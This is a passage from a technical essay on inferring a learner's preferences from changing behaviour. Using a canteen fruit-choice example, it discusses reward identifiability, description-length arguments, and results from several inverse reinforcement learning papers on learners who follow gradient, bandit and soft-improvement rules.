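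The greedy pair can still fit her behaviour if the reward depends on the history. She then wants an apple on Monday and a banana on Tuesday, and gets what she wants both times. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent, H, that can press two buttons. H presses button 0 until an outsider presses a third button, X. After that it presses button 1, and each further press of X makes it switch again. H may want button 0 pressed, in which case pressing X resembles coercive brain surgery. It may want button 1 pressed, in which case pressing X releases it from an annoying obligation. Or pressing X may change which of the two buttons gives it pleasure. Only the last reading makes H fully rational throughout, and it needs a reward that depends on how many times someone has pressed X.

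Some researchers treat a change in behaviour as a change in what someone wants. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies rewards that vary over time, for instance because preferences shift. Many reward sequences can fit the same behaviour, so the paper gives an efficient algorithm for finding one with the fewest switches. The method is designed for agents who already know what their options are worth, so in the canteen example it would record the woman's learning as a change of taste.

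The other degenerate pairs fit behaviour that changes over time without any added assumptions. The indifferent rule from the corollary's proof can produce any course of change. The sign-reversed pair also fits, because the learner can flip the sign of each reward as it arrives. A woman who suffers 10 units from every banana and 7 from every apple, but treats suffering as enjoyment when she updates her estimates, drifts towards bananas exactly as the banana-lover does.

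Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix on manipulation shows that a change in behaviour may rule out little. In their example, a person behaves one way when left alone and another way after, say, manipulative advertising. They consider two planners and two rewards. One planner is fully rational throughout, and the other is rational until the manipulation and controlled by it afterwards. One reward stays the same, and the other switches to fit the new behaviour. The change in behaviour rules out only one of the four combinations, a fully rational planner with an unchanged reward, so both rewards are still possible.

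We can do the same count for a learner. Suppose the woman likes only one of the two fruits, so every piece is either good or bad to her. Suppose also that whether she repeats her last choice depends only on whether it was good. Four learning rules fit this description and involve no chance. She takes an apple on Monday, a banana on Tuesday and a banana on Wednesday.

| Rule | If she likes bananas | If she likes apples |
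|---|---|---|
| Repeat after good, switch after bad | fits | fails on Tuesday |
| Switch after good, repeat after bad | fails on Tuesday | fits |
| Always repeat | fails on Tuesday | fails on Tuesday |
| Always switch | fails on Wednesday | fails on Wednesday |

Three days of behaviour exclude six of the eight pairs, leaving one rule for each taste. Both remaining pairs predict bananas from then on, so watching for longer would not separate them.

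Chan and colleagues study win-stay-lose-shift, the rule in the top row. They prove that a robot can work out every good or bad reward a person receives from her choices alone, if it is given the rule she follows. They note that the robot could learn just as much from someone who pressed one button after a good reward and another after a bad one, even though that person would not be trying to earn anything. In both cases, the robot is given the meaning of each choice. If those meanings were reversed, it would interpret every good reward as bad.

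Chan and colleagues also calculate that an observer who wants to identify the best of four options correctly nine times out of ten needs choices that carry at least 0.8 bits of information about which option is best. How much information the choices carry depends on what he knows about the learning rule. In the fruit example, suppose he considers both tastes equally likely at first. If he knows that she repeats her choice after good fruit and switches after bad, her choice on Tuesday gives him one bit, which is enough to identify her taste. If he thinks the opposite rule is equally likely, her choice gives him no information, because she is as likely to switch if she likes apples as if she likes bananas.

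So what he learns about her taste depends on how much more credible he finds one learning rule than its relabelled counterpart, just as it depended on his belief about planners when her habits were no longer changing.

A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* proposes to assume only that the agent learns. In the commenter's example, a small child sits in front of a cupcake and a cricket, puts the cricket in their mouth and cries. By the fiftieth repetition, the child reliably takes the cupcake and smiles, so we conclude that the child prefers cupcakes. This assumption is much weaker than full rationality, and most of us would accept it. But the assumption that learners come to do more of what they prefer is still normative, and the child's choices fit the opposite assumption equally well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that to prove anything about inferring a learner's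 preferences, we have to assume something about how she chooses and how she learns from experience.

### Does a short learning rule explain a long record best?

Preferring the simplest explanation did not separate a settled agent's planner from her reward, but it looks more promising for a learner. A learner's record is long and changes over time, and a short rule with two numbers accounts for its even start, its drift and its end point.

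Suppose the observer has ten years of records, or 2,500 choices. Listing them takes 2,500 bits. A program containing her learning rule and the values 10 and 7 might take 400 bits. If she takes bananas about four days in five, recording her actual choices takes about another 1,800 bits. The total is 2,200 bits, 300 fewer than the list. If we halve the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, the explanation with the learning rule is about 2^300 times as probable as the list. This seems to be evidence that the fruits are worth 10 and 7 to her.

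It is excellent evidence about how her choices come about. But the observer can take the same 400-bit program and add an instruction to disregard whatever reward it is given. It then runs the same learning rule on the same two numbers, and he can put down her reward as zero. The indifferent rule in this pair, L_π, reproduces all her behaviour, and

$$K(L_\pi, 0) \le K(L, R) + c$$

where K is description length, as before, and c covers the extra instruction and the zero. If c is 20 bits, the total comes to 2,220. That is still far shorter than the list.

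The 20-bit difference also stays the same, because the two programs give the same probability to every choice and another ten years of records would lengthen both descriptions equally. A longer record strengthens the case for the learning rule over the list but doesn't help decide between the two rewards.

The proof in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* already applies to behaviour that changes over time, because the steps that build the degenerate pairs add the same number of bits however long the history is.

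Other rewards cost more. The sign-reversed pair needs only a couple of minus signs, but for an arbitrary reward R′ the description has to include R′ itself, as well as the numbers that drive her behaviour:

$$K(G', R') \le K(G, R) + K(R') + c$$

In the canteen, R′ consists of two numbers, so the apple-lover's description is only slightly longer than the banana-lover's. If R′ gave arbitrary values to thousands of situations, that description would be much longer. An observer who prefers simpler descriptions therefore has a reason to set aside needlessly detailed rewards, but hardly any reason to set aside the zero reward, the reversed reward or one that swaps apples and bananas.

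One might answer that the zero is just a label, and that her real reward is still in the program as the numbers 10 and 7. Another commenter on Armstrong's post takes the similar view that an agent has a reward if it works by predicting the results of its actions and choosing the action that maximises some quantity. The commenter grants that such an agent could behave exactly like H, which does not work this way. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether someone has a reward in this sense, because that depends on what goes on inside her.

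Looking inside the demonstrator may not settle the question either, as with Alice at the poker table. The comments also discuss a chess program that goes out of its way to keep its bishops. Its goal may be to keep them, or its goal may be to win and bad programming makes it overvalue bishops. Either way, the code has a large number next to "bishop". The shortest program for the apple-lover's choices likewise has a 10 next to "banana", which combines 7 units of enjoyment and 3 of upbringing.

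## What can be recovered when the learning rule is known?

The banana-lover and the apple-lover make the same choices only because they learn differently. One takes her enjoyment of each fruit at face value, and the other corrects it by 3 units first. Suppose the observer knows that the woman in the canteen takes her enjoyment at face value, and also knows her β, her starting estimates and how far each piece of fruit moves those estimates. If apples were worth 10 to her and bananas 7, she would be drifting towards apples. She is drifting towards bananas, so he can reject that reward.

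Once the observer knows the rule L, the reward R is the only unknown. He can score each candidate reward by the probability it gives to the choices she made:

$$P(a_1,\ldots,a_T \mid R) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} L(R,h_t)(a_t)$$

Here h_t is the history before step t, and L(R, h_t)(a_t) is the probability that the rule assigns to her actual choice. The data can single out a reward only if no other reward assigns the same probabilities to every possible record. Some rules fail this test. For example, the indifferent rule assigns the same probabilities under every reward, so knowing that she follows it would not help him.

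### A taste revealed by buttons that do nothing

In Giles and Chan's apple-and-banana example, one action is meant to give an apple and the other a banana, but each gives the wrong fruit with probability ε. The observer sees which action the demonstrator takes and which fruit she gets. He starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer either fruit, so he can learn at most 1 bit about her preference. Giles and Chan measure how much he learns by *mutual information*, the average reduction in his uncertainty.

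Suppose the fruit she likes is worth 1 to her, the other is worth −1, and β is 2. A settled demonstrator knows how the machine works, so she presses the button for the fruit she likes 98% of the time if the machine never errs, and presses at random if ε is 0.5.

A learner knows nothing about the machine. She values each button at the average of what it has given her so far, and an untried button at zero. Her first press is random. If it brings a fruit she likes, that button is now worth 1 to her and the other 0, so she presses it again with probability 88%. If it brings the other fruit, she presses it again with probability 12%. Neither figure depends on ε, because she reacts to the fruit she got. After two presses, the observer has learned this much on average:

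| Chance of the wrong fruit (ε) | From a settled demonstrator | From a learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.79 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 0.4 | 0.20 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |

The learner is a better source than the settled demonstrator only when the machine is unreliable. At ε = 0.5 her advantage fades with time, because her averages for both buttons approach zero and she ends up pressing at random too. Giles and Chan saw a similar early spike in information in their larger simulations of learners who average their results. They suggest that a choice is easier to trace to a particular experience when the learner has had few of them.

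The starting estimates matter as much as the updates. In an environment with four states and three actions, Giles and Chan chose one reward and derived three more from it by potential-based shaping. A Boltzmann demonstrator that has finished learning behaves identically under all four rewards, so the observer's probability for the true one stayed at 25%. When they instead ran a learner with β = 5 for 500 episodes, that probability rose to 100%.

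The two women who differed in how much they enjoyed the walk to the canteen show why this works. One values a banana at 10 and an apple at 7. The other enjoys the walk more and values the fruits at 6 and 3. Once their estimates settle, both take a banana 80% of the time, because the difference is 3 for each woman. Suppose instead that both are new, start with an estimate of 0 for each fruit, and happen to try a banana first. The first woman then compares 10 with 0 and takes another banana with probability 99%, while the second compares 6 with 0 and does so with probability 94%. Shaping shifts the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, but it does not shift the initial estimate for an untried fruit, so an observer who knows that both women start from 0 can tell them apart.

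### How wrong can the rule be?

Giles and Chan also tested what happens if the observer assumes the wrong learning rule. Their simulated demonstrator moved around a grid of 25 squares, sometimes slipping sideways. One square was a hole, and two gave rewards, each worth a whole number from 0 to 4. The observer began by giving each of the 25 possible pairs of reward values a probability of 4%.

After 181 episodes, an observer who mistook a learner for a settled demonstrator gave the true reward a probability only slightly above 4%. An observer who mistook a settled demonstrator for a learner did about as badly. The early episodes misled the first observer most, and his inferences improved as the learner's behaviour settled. Giles and Chan see this as support for the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before recording their demonstrations.

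A smaller mistake about the learning rule did less harm. A learner can judge an action by all the rewards that followed it in the episode, or by the first reward plus her current estimate of the rewards after that. The TD-lambda family of rules mixes the two, with a parameter that runs from 0 (rely on the estimate) to 1 (rely on what followed). When the true parameter was 0.5, the observer could assume any value from 0 to 0.8 and still give the true reward a probability of at least 20%. Only the worst mismatches did about as badly as assuming no learning.

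This is encouraging, but the test covers only one kind of error. Under every rule in the family, a larger reward is stronger evidence in favor of the action that led to it. The rules differ in how they spread the credit over earlier actions. None resembles the rule of the apple-lover, who corrects her enjoyment before she learns from it.

In the same grid, learners revealed more than settled demonstrators when choices were noisy (β = 2) and less when choices were sharp (β = 10). In small random environments, each episode from a learner carried less information than one from a settled demonstrator, but the total over 200 episodes was higher. Giles and Chan explain that a settled demonstrator repeatedly shows what the best behaviour is, while a learner gives many smaller pieces of information about how she liked each thing she has just tried. The experiments, from 2020, involved no people,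 and Giles and Chan leave open whether their model suits human learning.

### Working back from an improved policy

A different approach treats learning as a series of policies, each better than the last. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) give the example of Alice, who learns a Japanese board game from her grandfather. Her friend Bob speaks only French, so nobody can explain the game to him, but he sees her strategy improve until she beats her grandfather. The question is whether Bob could work out the aim of the game and then outplay them both.

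Their observer assumes that the learner improves steadily, so that each new policy earns more of her reward in total than the one before. This assumption alone does not yield a formula for the reward, so they model each improvement as a *soft policy improvement*. The learner works out how good each action would be if she took it now and followed her old policy π₁ afterwards. Her new policy π₂ then favours the better actions:

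$$\pi_2(a \mid s) \propto \exp\bigl(Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)/\lambda\bigr)$$

Here Q^{π₁} is the value of the action, including a bonus for keeping choices random, and λ is the weight on that bonus, as in Cao and colleagues' model of a settled agent.

The observer can now work backwards. Taking logarithms shows that λ log π₂(a | s) equals the value Q^{π₁}(s, a) minus a number that depends only on the state. Shifting all the values in a state by the same amount is what potential-based shaping does. So λ log π₂ is itself a table of action values, for a shaped version of the true reward. An action's value consists of its immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. Subtracting what follows leaves the immediate reward:

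$$\bar r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + \lambda\gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s') \,\|\, \pi_2(\cdot \mid s')\bigr)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies differ in state s′. The observer therefore needs two consecutive policies, the transition probabilities 𝒯, the discount factor γ, and λ.

If the learner has stopped improving, the two policies are the same and the second term vanishes, leaving λ log π, one of the rewards that Cao and colleagues' formula allows for a settled agent. Jacq and colleagues prove that shaping does not change a soft improvement, so the observer cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping, however many of this learner's improvements he watches. But he no longer needs an expert, because he can recover the reward, up to shaping, from two poor policies. If he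 also knows that the reward depends only on the state and that the environment is deterministic, he can recover it up to a constant.

Jacq and colleagues first tried the formula in a small grid. A learner that moved at random scored −19.7, then 0.72 after one soft improvement. The observer recovered a reward from these two policies, trained on it and scored 5.68, the best possible score. In a harder version, the observer saw only 1,000 moves from each policy and assumed a λ of 0.7 when the true value was 0.3. It still outscored learners that used two kinds of soft improvement, and one whose policies moved in random steps towards the best policy. It averaged slightly less than a learner that used Q-learning, a standard method that updates estimates of action values (3.65 against 3.99), though the spread was wide.

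They then experimented with simulated robots. On a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1, the observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 with three robots and −0.99 with a one-legged hopper. They suspect that the hopper's frequent early falls made lying on the ground look rewarding. A high score shows that the recovered reward is good for training in the same environment, but not that it is the true reward, since a shaped version of the true reward would train the observer towards the same behaviour.

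### A learner who follows the gradient

Ramponi and colleagues object that many learning algorithms do not improve steadily, and that people make mistakes that set them back. They assume instead that the learner changes her policy in the direction that would raise her total reward fastest. A step in this direction can still lower that reward if it is too long.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as "ate a banana" and "ate an apple", and ω is the list of unknown weights. The learner's policy depends on a list of numbers θ. Let ψ(θ) be the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy, so that her expected total reward is ω · ψ(θ). Write G_t for the matrix that records how much each total changes when she nudges each number in θ at step t. The gradient of her expected reward is then G_t ω, and her rule is

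$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha_t\, G_t\, \omega$$

where α_t is the step size. To begin with, let the observer know the policies, the matrices and the step sizes. Write Δ_t for the change θ_{t+1} − θ_t. Every step gives him a set of linear equations, Δ_t = α_t G_t ω, in which only ω is unknown. With noisy data the equations will not agree exactly, so he looks for the weights that minimise the total squared error:

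$$\min_\omega \sum_{t=1}^{m} \bigl\| \Delta_t - \alpha_t G_t\, \omega \bigr\|^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to ω to zero gives

$$\Bigl(\sum_t \alpha_t^2\, G_t^\top G_t\Bigr)\, \omega = \sum_t \alpha_t\, G_t^\top \Delta_t$$

and if the matrix on the left has an inverse, the estimate is

$$\hat\omega = \Bigl(\sum_t \alpha_t^2\, G_t^\top G_t\Bigr)^{-1} \sum_t \alpha_t\, G_t^\top \Delta_t$$

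The matrix has an inverse unless some non-zero change v to the weights would have left every step the same, meaning G_t v = 0 for all t. If such a v exists, the observer cannot distinguish ω from ω + v.

In the canteen example, let a single number θ set the woman's chance of taking a banana, p = 1/(1 + e^{−θ}). At θ = 0 she takes each fruit half the time. Her reward is 10 for a banana and 7 for an apple. The gradient of her expected reward is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two rewards, or 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. With a step size of 0.1, she moves θ to 0.075, and her chance of taking a banana rises to 51.9%. The observer divides 0.075 by 0.1 × 0.25 and finds that a banana is worth 3 more than an apple. He cannot recover the two rewards themselves, because adding the same amount to both leaves the step unchanged. Fixing the apple's reward at zero removes this ambiguity.

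Ramponi and colleagues also offer a version of the estimate that penalises large weights and has a solution even when the matrix has no inverse. With a very small penalty, it would give the banana about 1.5 and the apple about −1.5. The difference is still 3, but the individual values depend on the observer's preference for small weights.

Shaping causes the same failure. It changes the total reward from any starting state by the same amount under every policy, so it does not affect the gradient. If the features can express a shaping term, a gradient learner takes the same steps with or without it. Giles and Chan's learner revealed the shaping because it kept a table of values that started at zero. So what an observer can recover depends on which rule the learner follows, even if the observer knows that rule perfectly.

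Observing a gradient learner rules out the zero reward, because a learner with ω = 0 would not move. Observing an exactly optimal agent does not, since any behavior is optimal under zero reward. The gradient learner's steps also rule out the reversed reward, because the observer assumes that she ascends the gradient. A learner descending the gradient would take the same steps if every sign in ω were flipped. Knowing the step size, including its sign, therefore determines both the sign and the scale of the reward.

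In practice the observer has to estimate G_t from samples of behaviour. Ramponi and colleagues' error bound falls with the square root of the number of trajectories per policy. Watching more learning steps shrinks only part of the bound, because errors in the estimated gradients leave a bias. This bias hardly mattered in their 2020 experiments. They built a grid of five areas with reward weights of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0, and gave the observer the learner's true policy parameters. With enough sampled behaviour, the observer could recover the weights from a single learning step. They rescaled the weights before comparing them, so this test doesn't show whether the observer can recover their scale.

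Ramponi and colleagues then had the observer estimate the policies and step sizes instead of being given them. The method also worked with learners that did not follow the gradient, including one that used Q-learning. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the learner that did follow the gradient. On the simulated hopper, Ramponi and colleagues found a useful reward where the earlier method had failed, even though the training algorithm broke their assumption. Their method is probably robust because all these learners were built to raise their reward, and a step that raises the reward usually points at least roughly along the gradient.

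Ramponi and colleagues give a practical reason to watch a learner, using the example of a racing driver on a new circuit. An expert stays within a small, safe range of situations, so an observer learns little about the rest from her behaviour. A beginner gets into trouble and recovers, which shows the observer what the driver wants to avoid.

### When a learner gives up on an option

Guo and colleagues study what an observer can learn in the bandit setting from a single record of choices, without a batch of behaviour from each policy. In one of their examples, an automated procedure searches for the best way to charge a battery. The log shows which charging protocol the procedure tested in each round, and the observer wants to know how long batteries last under each protocol without repeating the experiments.

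Suppose the procedure is *successive elimination*. It tests all the remaining options in turn and keeps an average result for each. After n tests of each option, it gives every average a margin of error of

$$C(n) = \sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n}}$$

where T is the total number of rounds. It drops an option once that option's average falls more than two margins below the best one. Just before the drop, the gap between the averages was less than about 2C(n), and just after it was at least that. The observer can therefore estimate the true gap as

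$$\hat\Delta_i = 2\,C(n_i)$$

where n_i is the number of times the procedure tested option i before dropping it. With results scaled between 0 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, an option that survives 295 tests is about 0.5 worse than the best. One that survives 1,842 tests is only about 0.2 worse.

The *upper-confidence* rule never drops an option for good. In each round it picks the option with the highest sum of average and margin, which favours options it has tried less often. At the last test of a poor option i, its sum was just ahead. When the procedure next returns to the best option, that option's sum is ahead again. The two sums must have been nearly equal at the switch, so the gap between the averages is close to the difference between the margins:

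$$\hat\Delta_i = C(n_i) - C(n_{\text{best}})$$

If the procedure tries option i for the 62nd and last time after testing the best option 9,900 times, the margins are 0.545 for option i and 0.043 for the best option, which gives an estimated gap of 0.50.

In both cases, the observer can convert a count into a reward because he knows the margin, which is how large a difference the procedure required before it moved on. If he knows the form of the margin but not its constant, he can still tell, for example, whether one option is twice as far behind the best as another.

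The number of tests also limits how much anyone could learn. Guo and colleagues consider options that either succeed or fail, with success rates between 1/4 and 3/4. For any such problem and any demonstrator, they show that there is a second problem such that, on at least one of the two, the observer's expected error is at least

$$\frac{1}{16}\,\min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[n_i]}},\, 1\right)$$

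The bound holds even for an observer who knows the demonstrator's algorithm and the reward of the best option. The reason is that n_i noisy results cannot reliably separate two success rates that differ by much less than 1/√n_i. An observer who saw the results themselves would face the same limit, so one who sees only the choices cannot do better. The two estimators come close to it. Their error is at most a constant times

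$$\sqrt{\frac{\log\bigl(\mathbb{E}[n_i]\sqrt{K}\bigr)}{\mathbb{E}[n_i]}}$$

for K options, provided the record is long enough to show which option is best.

A demonstrator that learns efficiently therefore reveals little about the rewards of inferior options. A good bandit algorithm tests each of them only about log T times, so the lower bound on the estimation error shrinks like 1/√(log T). Halving the bound requires log T to quadruple, for example from 10,000 rounds to 10,000 trillion. Guo and colleagues make the estimates improve faster by widening the margins, so that the demonstrator explores more and loses more reward. With two options, the smallest achievable error is of the order of the square root of the ratio of the gap to the demonstrator's total regret. Consistent with this, the mean squared error in their simulations fell roughly in inverse proportion to the regret. The worst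 options were the hardest to estimate because the demonstrator stopped choosing them soonest. With battery lifetimes drawn from a mixture of laboratory data and physical simulation, the estimates for 20 charging protocols improved as the record of the demonstrator's choices grew longer.

### Recovering what the learner believes

Guo and colleagues studied two demonstrators that follow fixed formulas, and left learners who choose partly at random as an open problem. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) study such learners in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, but they try to recover the learner's current estimates of the rewards, which may differ from the true rewards. They argue that, without further information, these estimates are all that the learner's actions can reveal about reward.

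Their starting point is *Thompson sampling*, in which the learner picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given what she has seen. These probabilities have no convenient formula, so they study a family of close approximations:

$$q_a = F\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \kappa}{\sigma_a}\right)$$

Here q_a is the probability of choosing option a, μ_a is her estimate of its reward and σ_a is her uncertainty about it. F is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1, and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To invert the formula, the observer applies F⁻¹ to both sides. The unknown κ cancels when he compares two options:

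$$\mu_a - \mu_b = \sigma_a F^{-1}(q_a) - \sigma_b F^{-1}(q_b)$$

The observer can calculate the demonstrator's uncertainties from the record of her choices if he knows how uncertain she was at the start and how noisy the rewards are. If he also knows F and her exact choice probabilities, he can recover the gap between her estimates exactly.

The observer usually has to estimate the choice probabilities, and inverting them becomes unstable as the learner settles on one option. Take two options with an uncertainty of 1 each, and let F be the normal distribution function. If the learner picks one option 80% of the time, the inferred gap between them is 1.68, and mistaking 80% for 80.5% changes it to 1.72. If she picks it 99% of the time, the gap is 4.65, and mistaking 99% for 99.5% changes it to 5.15. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which she still chooses both options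 reasonably often, and a fast learner produces few of these.

Their method still works when the learner only roughly follows the formula, but its error grows with the mismatch. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume less about how she learns. In one of their models, she only has to do well in the long run. In the other, she chooses by the Boltzmann formula, but her estimates may approach the truth in any way that is fast enough.

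Recovering the learner's estimates is a more modest goal than recovering her reward, and in the canteen an observer can recover the estimates and still get the reward wrong. With Boltzmann choice, the gap between her estimates is the logarithm of the odds divided by β. If she takes a banana four times as often as an apple and β is 0.46, the gap is log 4 / 0.46, or about 3 in favour of bananas. The observer would get the same gap for the banana-lover and the apple-lover, since both have the same estimates every day. That gap matches the banana-lover's reward but has the wrong sign for the apple-lover's.

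## Which unknown parts of a learning rule can stand in for a different reward?

The apple-lover's learning rule hides her taste because it contains a correction of exactly the right size. Even an observer who rules out such a coincidence may not know how fast someone learns, what she expected before her first bite, or how good a result has to be to satisfy her. To see how much each of these unknowns can hide, we can assume the observer knows everything about the rule except that one.

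### How fast she learns

Suppose the woman in the canteen is a gradient learner choosing between bananas and apples. Let θ be the logarithm of her odds of taking a banana, p her chance of taking one, and d the amount by which she values a banana above an apple. With a step size of α, each step moves θ by α p(1 − p) d. The observer sees θ go from 0 to 0.5, which raises her chance of taking a banana from 50% to 62%. Since p(1 − p) was 0.25 at the start,

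$$0.5 = \alpha \times 0.25 \times d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha d = 2$$

The observer can infer only the product of the demonstrator's step size and the difference in reward. This product is 2 whether the demonstrator values a banana 20 units more than an apple and learns with a step size of 0.1, or values it 2 units more and learns with a step size of 1.

A second step tests whether the step size is constant. At θ = 0.5, p(1 − p) is 0.235, so a constant step size would move θ by another 0.47, to 0.97. If the observer finds θ at 0.9 instead, the product of the step size and d has dropped from 2 to 0.40 / 0.235, or about 1.70. Either her step size has shrunk by 15% or, if he allows tastes to change, her preference for bananas has weakened by 15%. If her taste has not changed, d could still be 20, with the step size falling from 0.1 to 0.085, or 2, with the step size falling from 1 to 0.85.

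Even the estimate αd = 2 depends on how the learner stores her inclinations. *Small steps no more* (2025) studies a learner with a separate parameter for each option, who chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its parameter. With two options, one parameter rises as the other falls, so the log-odds move twice as far as they would with a single parameter, given the same step size and reward. An observer who assumed this learner would infer αd = 1. Both versions predict 0.97 for the next step, so the observer can't tell from the choices which is right.

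Assuming that the learner eventually chooses well doesn't help the observer bound her step size. The same paper proves that, with any constant step size, the probability of taking the best option goes to one, provided no two options are worth the same. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) bounds the regret of the same learner and does need a small step size, but how small depends on the gaps between the rewards, which neither the learner nor the observer knows in advance.

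An observer who can see single updates learns a little more, because this learner reacts to one reward at a time. Suppose she chooses each fruit half the time, with a step size of 0.1. A banana worth 10 moves her log-odds by 1 towards bananas, and an apple worth 7 moves them by 0.7 towards apples, so she drifts towards bananas by 0.15 a day on average. If the fruits were worth 3 and 0, the average drift would be the same, but eating an apple would not change her log-odds. Seeing single updates therefore lets the observer detect a constant added to both rewards, which can't be detected from the average drift. But other versions of the algorithm subtract a baseline from every reward before updating. If the observer doesn't know the baseline, rewards of 10 and 7 with a baseline of 7 produce the same updates as rewards of 3 and 0 without one.

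Ramponi and colleagues face the step-size problem when they stop telling the observer how fast the learner learns. Their algorithm then searches for the reward weights ω and all the step sizes together, requiring each step size to be at least a small positive number ε. It alternates between two calculations. Given the step sizes, it finds the weights that best fit the observed moves. Given the weights, it sets each step size to

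$$\hat\alpha_t = \max\left(\varepsilon,\ \frac{g_t^\top \Delta_t}{g_t^\top g_t}\right), \qquad g_t = G_t\,\omega$$

where Δ_t is the observed change in the policy parameters and g_t is the gradient that the weights imply. Each calculation usually has a single best answer, but the combined problem does not. Doubling all the weights and halving all the step sizes leaves the fit unchanged, as long as no step size falls below ε.

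In the canteen, an ε of 0.01 would limit d to 170, because the smaller of the two products was 1.70. That limit comes from the observer's choice of ε rather than from anything the woman did. Requiring positive step sizes does rule out the possibility that she values a banana 20 units less than an apple and has a step size of −0.1, which would make her learn in the wrong direction. The algorithm can therefore recover the direction of the weights but not their length.

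The problem disappears if the observer sees the learner's gradients. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) considers an observer who watches an adversary's sensor, such as a radar, tune its settings. The observer also receives noisy gradients of the sensor's expected reward. A gradient is the slope of the reward, so with enough of them the observer can reconstruct the reward up to a constant, however large the sensor's steps are. Someone watching a colleague choose fruit doesn't receive gradients and sees only the result of each step.

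### Three options and a more flexible step

With two options, an observer who knows only that the step size is positive can tell which option is better but not by how much. With three, what the observer can infer depends more on their assumptions about the step size.

Suppose the canteen also serves soup, pasta and salad, worth r₁, r₂ and r₃ to the woman. She has one parameter per dish and starts by choosing each dish a third of the time. After one step her parameters have moved by (0.3, 0.1, −0.4). For an ordinary gradient learner, each parameter moves by

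$$\Delta_a = \frac{\alpha}{3}\,(r_a - \bar r)$$

where r̄ is the average of the three rewards. The rewards therefore differ from their average in the proportions 3 : 1 : −4. Rewards of (7, 5, 0) fit with a step size of 0.3, and so do (14, 10, 0) with a step size of 0.15. An unknown common step size hides only the scale, and the constant is unidentifiable anyway. Soup comes first, and the gap between pasta and salad is two and a half times the gap between soup and pasta.

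The observer can partly check whether the step size is the same for all dishes. Lattimore proves that if it is, and the learner starts from equal probabilities, her parameters always sum to zero, as 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4 do. But the observer can't check the sum if he sees only her choice probabilities, since adding the same number to every parameter leaves the probabilities unchanged.

She may learn faster about some dishes than others because she pays more attention to them, so suppose each dish has its own positive step size. The observer can then learn only from the direction of each move, not its size. He can tell from the directions that soup and pasta are worth more than the average of the three dishes, and salad less. Pasta may be the best, for example if the rewards for soup, pasta and salad are (5, 7, 0) and the step sizes are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3. If he sees only her choice probabilities,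 he can't even tell whether pasta is above the average.

If the observer assumes that the separate step sizes stay constant, he can tell these two explanations apart after two steps. Under (7, 5, 0) with the common step size of 0.3, her parameters would next move by about (0.29, 0.02, −0.31). Under (5, 7, 0) with the three separate step sizes, they would move by about (0.14, 0.08, −0.30).

### When one dish affects another

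Learning about one dish may also change how she feels about another. A good pasta might make her more inclined to try the soup, perhaps because the same cook made both. We can describe this by multiplying the gradient by a *step matrix* instead of a single number, whose off-diagonal entries let one dish affect another.

Some standard learning algorithms use such matrices. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the *natural policy gradient*, which corrects the gradient with the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how strongly the choice probabilities respond to each parameter. In the banana example, the log-odds of a learner using this method would move by 0.5 at every step, reaching 1.0 after two steps instead of 0.97. An observer who saw 1.0 could equally conclude that the learner was using the ordinary gradient with a step size that had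 grown by 6%.

A matrix is *positive definite* if it is symmetric and always turns a vector by less than 90 degrees. With such a step matrix, a small enough step always raises the learner's expected reward. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, prove the converse. Write Δ for the learner's move and y for the gradient of her expected reward. If Δ · y is above zero, then the matrix

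$$M = \frac{y\,y^\top}{y^\top \Delta} + \sum_i u_i u_i^\top$$

is positive definite, where the vectors u_i span all the directions at right angles to Δ. Multiplying M by Δ gives y, because the u terms vanish. The inverse of M is therefore a step matrix that turns the gradient y into the move Δ.

Shoji and colleagues wanted to show that a wide class of successful learning rules has a common form. For the observer, the result is bad news. If he allows any positive-definite step matrix, he can explain the move with any reward for which Δ · y is above zero. In the canteen, this leaves him with one inequality:

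$$0.3\,r_1 + 0.1\,r_2 - 0.4\,r_3 > 0$$

Salad can't be the best dish, but the inequality rules out little else. For example, rewards of (0, 5, 1) satisfy it, and they make soup the worst dish even though her inclination towards soup grew the most.

The matrix needed for (0, 5, 1) is extreme, however. We can measure this by the *condition number*, which says how many times more a matrix stretches vectors in its most favoured direction than in its least favoured. Shoji and colleagues show that the smallest condition number that works is

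$$\kappa = \frac{1 + |\sin \psi|}{1 - |\sin \psi|}$$

where ψ is the angle between the move and the gradient. For rewards of (7, 5, 0) the angle is zero and κ is 1. For (5, 7, 0), κ is about 3.3, and for (0, 5, 1) it is about 1,450. An observer who is prepared to limit the condition number can therefore exclude the more far-fetched rewards. To conclude from this one step that soup is the best, though, he would have to limit it to about 1.77, which is a strong assumption about someone's learning.

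Observing more steps also narrows the possible rewards. If she is an ordinary gradient learner with rewards of (7, 5, 0), her next step gives a second inequality, roughly r₁ > 0.16 r₂ + 0.84 r₃. This rules out (0, 5, 1) whatever the matrix, but (5, 7, 0) remains possible.

If the observer allows any step matrix, he can rule out only rewards that are the same for every dish, because their gradient is zero and no matrix can turn zero into a move. For any other reward, some matrix turns its gradient into the move he saw. This includes (0, 2, 7), under which every step takes her in the wrong direction.

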